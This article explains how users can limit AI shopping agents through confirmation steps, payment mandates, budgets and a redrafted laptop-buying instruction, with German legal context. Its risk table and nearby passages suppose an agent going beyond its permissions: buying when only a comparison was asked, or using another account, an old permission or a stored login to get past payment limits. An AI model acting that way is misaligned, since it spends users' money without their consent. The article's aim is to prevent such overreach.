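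A third test, *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), covers whole baskets that must stay within a budget, taking coupons into account. Each task starts from a hidden basket that meets every requirement, so a solution always exists. Fixed checks and AI evaluators grade the results, and the AI evaluators agreed with expert-reviewed human judgements in about 97% of cases. That suggests a second AI system might be able to flag a gaming laptop as a poor choice for office work. It would still be wrong occasionally, so it is better suited to asking the user a question than to deciding whether an order is valid.

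These results have limited value for predicting how the laptop order would go. Companies have since released stronger models, and the tests were deliberately harder than buying one laptop below a fixed price. An agent could also score low without overspending, by recommending the wrong product or missing a requirement unrelated to price.

The scores measure how well agents choose products, not how often an agent buys when it should have asked first. Even a reliable agent might do so once in a thousand tasks, and the user cannot tell in advance which task that will be. If the user withholds the payment card and the agent has no other way to order, it cannot make the purchase, however often it errs.

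### The cost of tight limits

Tight limits take time to write. A user who specifies the model, the shop and the price has already done most of the shopping, and the agent only places the order. Tight limits can also rule out good results. An agent with a strict price limit of €1,200 will pass over an excellent laptop at €1,210, and one restricted to three shops will miss a sale at a fourth.

Confirmation is a compromise in which the agent searches freely and the user makes the final decision. Many people seem to want this. The Conversation (2026) cites a recent Bain & Company survey in which most consumers said they would not want an agent to complete a purchase on its own. Their answer may depend, however, on whether they are buying toothpaste or a laptop, and on how many purchases they have already made through an agent.

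If an agent asks for approval often, its user is likely to start approving without reading. This can leave the user legally worse off than if the agent had never asked, because someone who approves a basket at €1,900 can no longer say that the agent exceeded its authority. German law generally binds people who knowingly sign something unread. They can avoid the contract only if they had a definite but mistaken idea of what it contained. A user who approves the basket believing that it costs less than €1,200 might meet this test, but would have to prove it.

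An agent should therefore ask for confirmation only when an action is expensive, unusual or hard to undo. Luitel gives bank transfers and the release of medical records as examples, and Busch's circuit-breakers work similarly. The agent should also explain why it is asking. "This laptop is €700 over your limit" is harder to miss than a full order summary with a button underneath. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, likewise want agents to explain themselves before they act as well as afterwards, so that users can prevent mistakes instead of only correcting them.

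Broader instructions take less effort to write but leave more for the agent, and perhaps later a court, to infer. For everyday shopping, it is sensible to give the agent a wide choice of products and a firm monthly budget, which limits how much the user can lose if the agent buys the wrong things.

Users should also end permissions they no longer need. AP2 recommends that agents let users see and manage their active mandates, and notify them even when the agent is meant to buy on its own. A user who can't see which mandates are active could easily forget that an assistant still has permission, given last spring, to buy concert tickets.

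### The laptop instruction, redrafted

The original instruction was "Buy me a laptop for work, at most €1,200." A safer version has two stages:

> Find three new laptops for office work, each with at least 16 GB of memory, a weight under 1.6 kg and no separate graphics card. Show me the models, shops and full prices, then wait.
>
> Once I approve the list, buy one of these laptops, once, from the shop shown, for at most €1,200 including delivery. Do not add insurance, a subscription or anything else. If you have not bought one by Friday at 6 p.m., stop and tell me.

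Wording alone does not fully protect the user, so during the first stage the agent should also have no means of payment and no access to a shopping account. After approving the list, the user should sign a mandate that names the three models and their shops, allows one payment of at most €1,200 and expires on Friday evening. A user who wants only a comparison would send the first paragraph, add "Do not buy anything", and not sign a mandate.

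The table shows what these measures would do about the four unwanted outcomes if the shop and the agent both use AP2.

| Unwanted outcome | What blocks or flags it | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming laptop for €1,150 | The agent shows the models first, and the seller rejects any model not on the approved list | The user approves the gaming laptop without looking closely, or an approved model proves unsuitable |
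| Suitable laptop for €1,900 | The credential provider refuses to release the payment | The agent orders through another account or payment method |
| Insurance at €15 a month | The seller rejects the extra item, and the mandate allows only one payment | The insurance is part of the laptop's terms and does not appear as a separate item |
| Purchase instead of a comparison | The agent has no mandate and no means of payment | The agent uses an older permission or a stored login |

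A stored login is a particular problem in Germany, where many online shops let customers pay by invoice after ordering. The agent can conclude a contract without a card, so a payment limit does not stop it. A user who wants only a comparison should log the agent out of such accounts or use a shop setting that requires approval for every order.

Users who worry more about an expensive mistake than about bargaining could also show the seller their price ceiling. If the agent then ordered the €1,900 laptop by some other route, the seller would at least have known that the user had not agreed to that price.

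The redrafted instruction takes a few minutes longer to write and requires the user to look at a list of three laptops. That effort is reasonable to avoid a dispute over €1,900, but few people would make it when buying a packet of printer paper.
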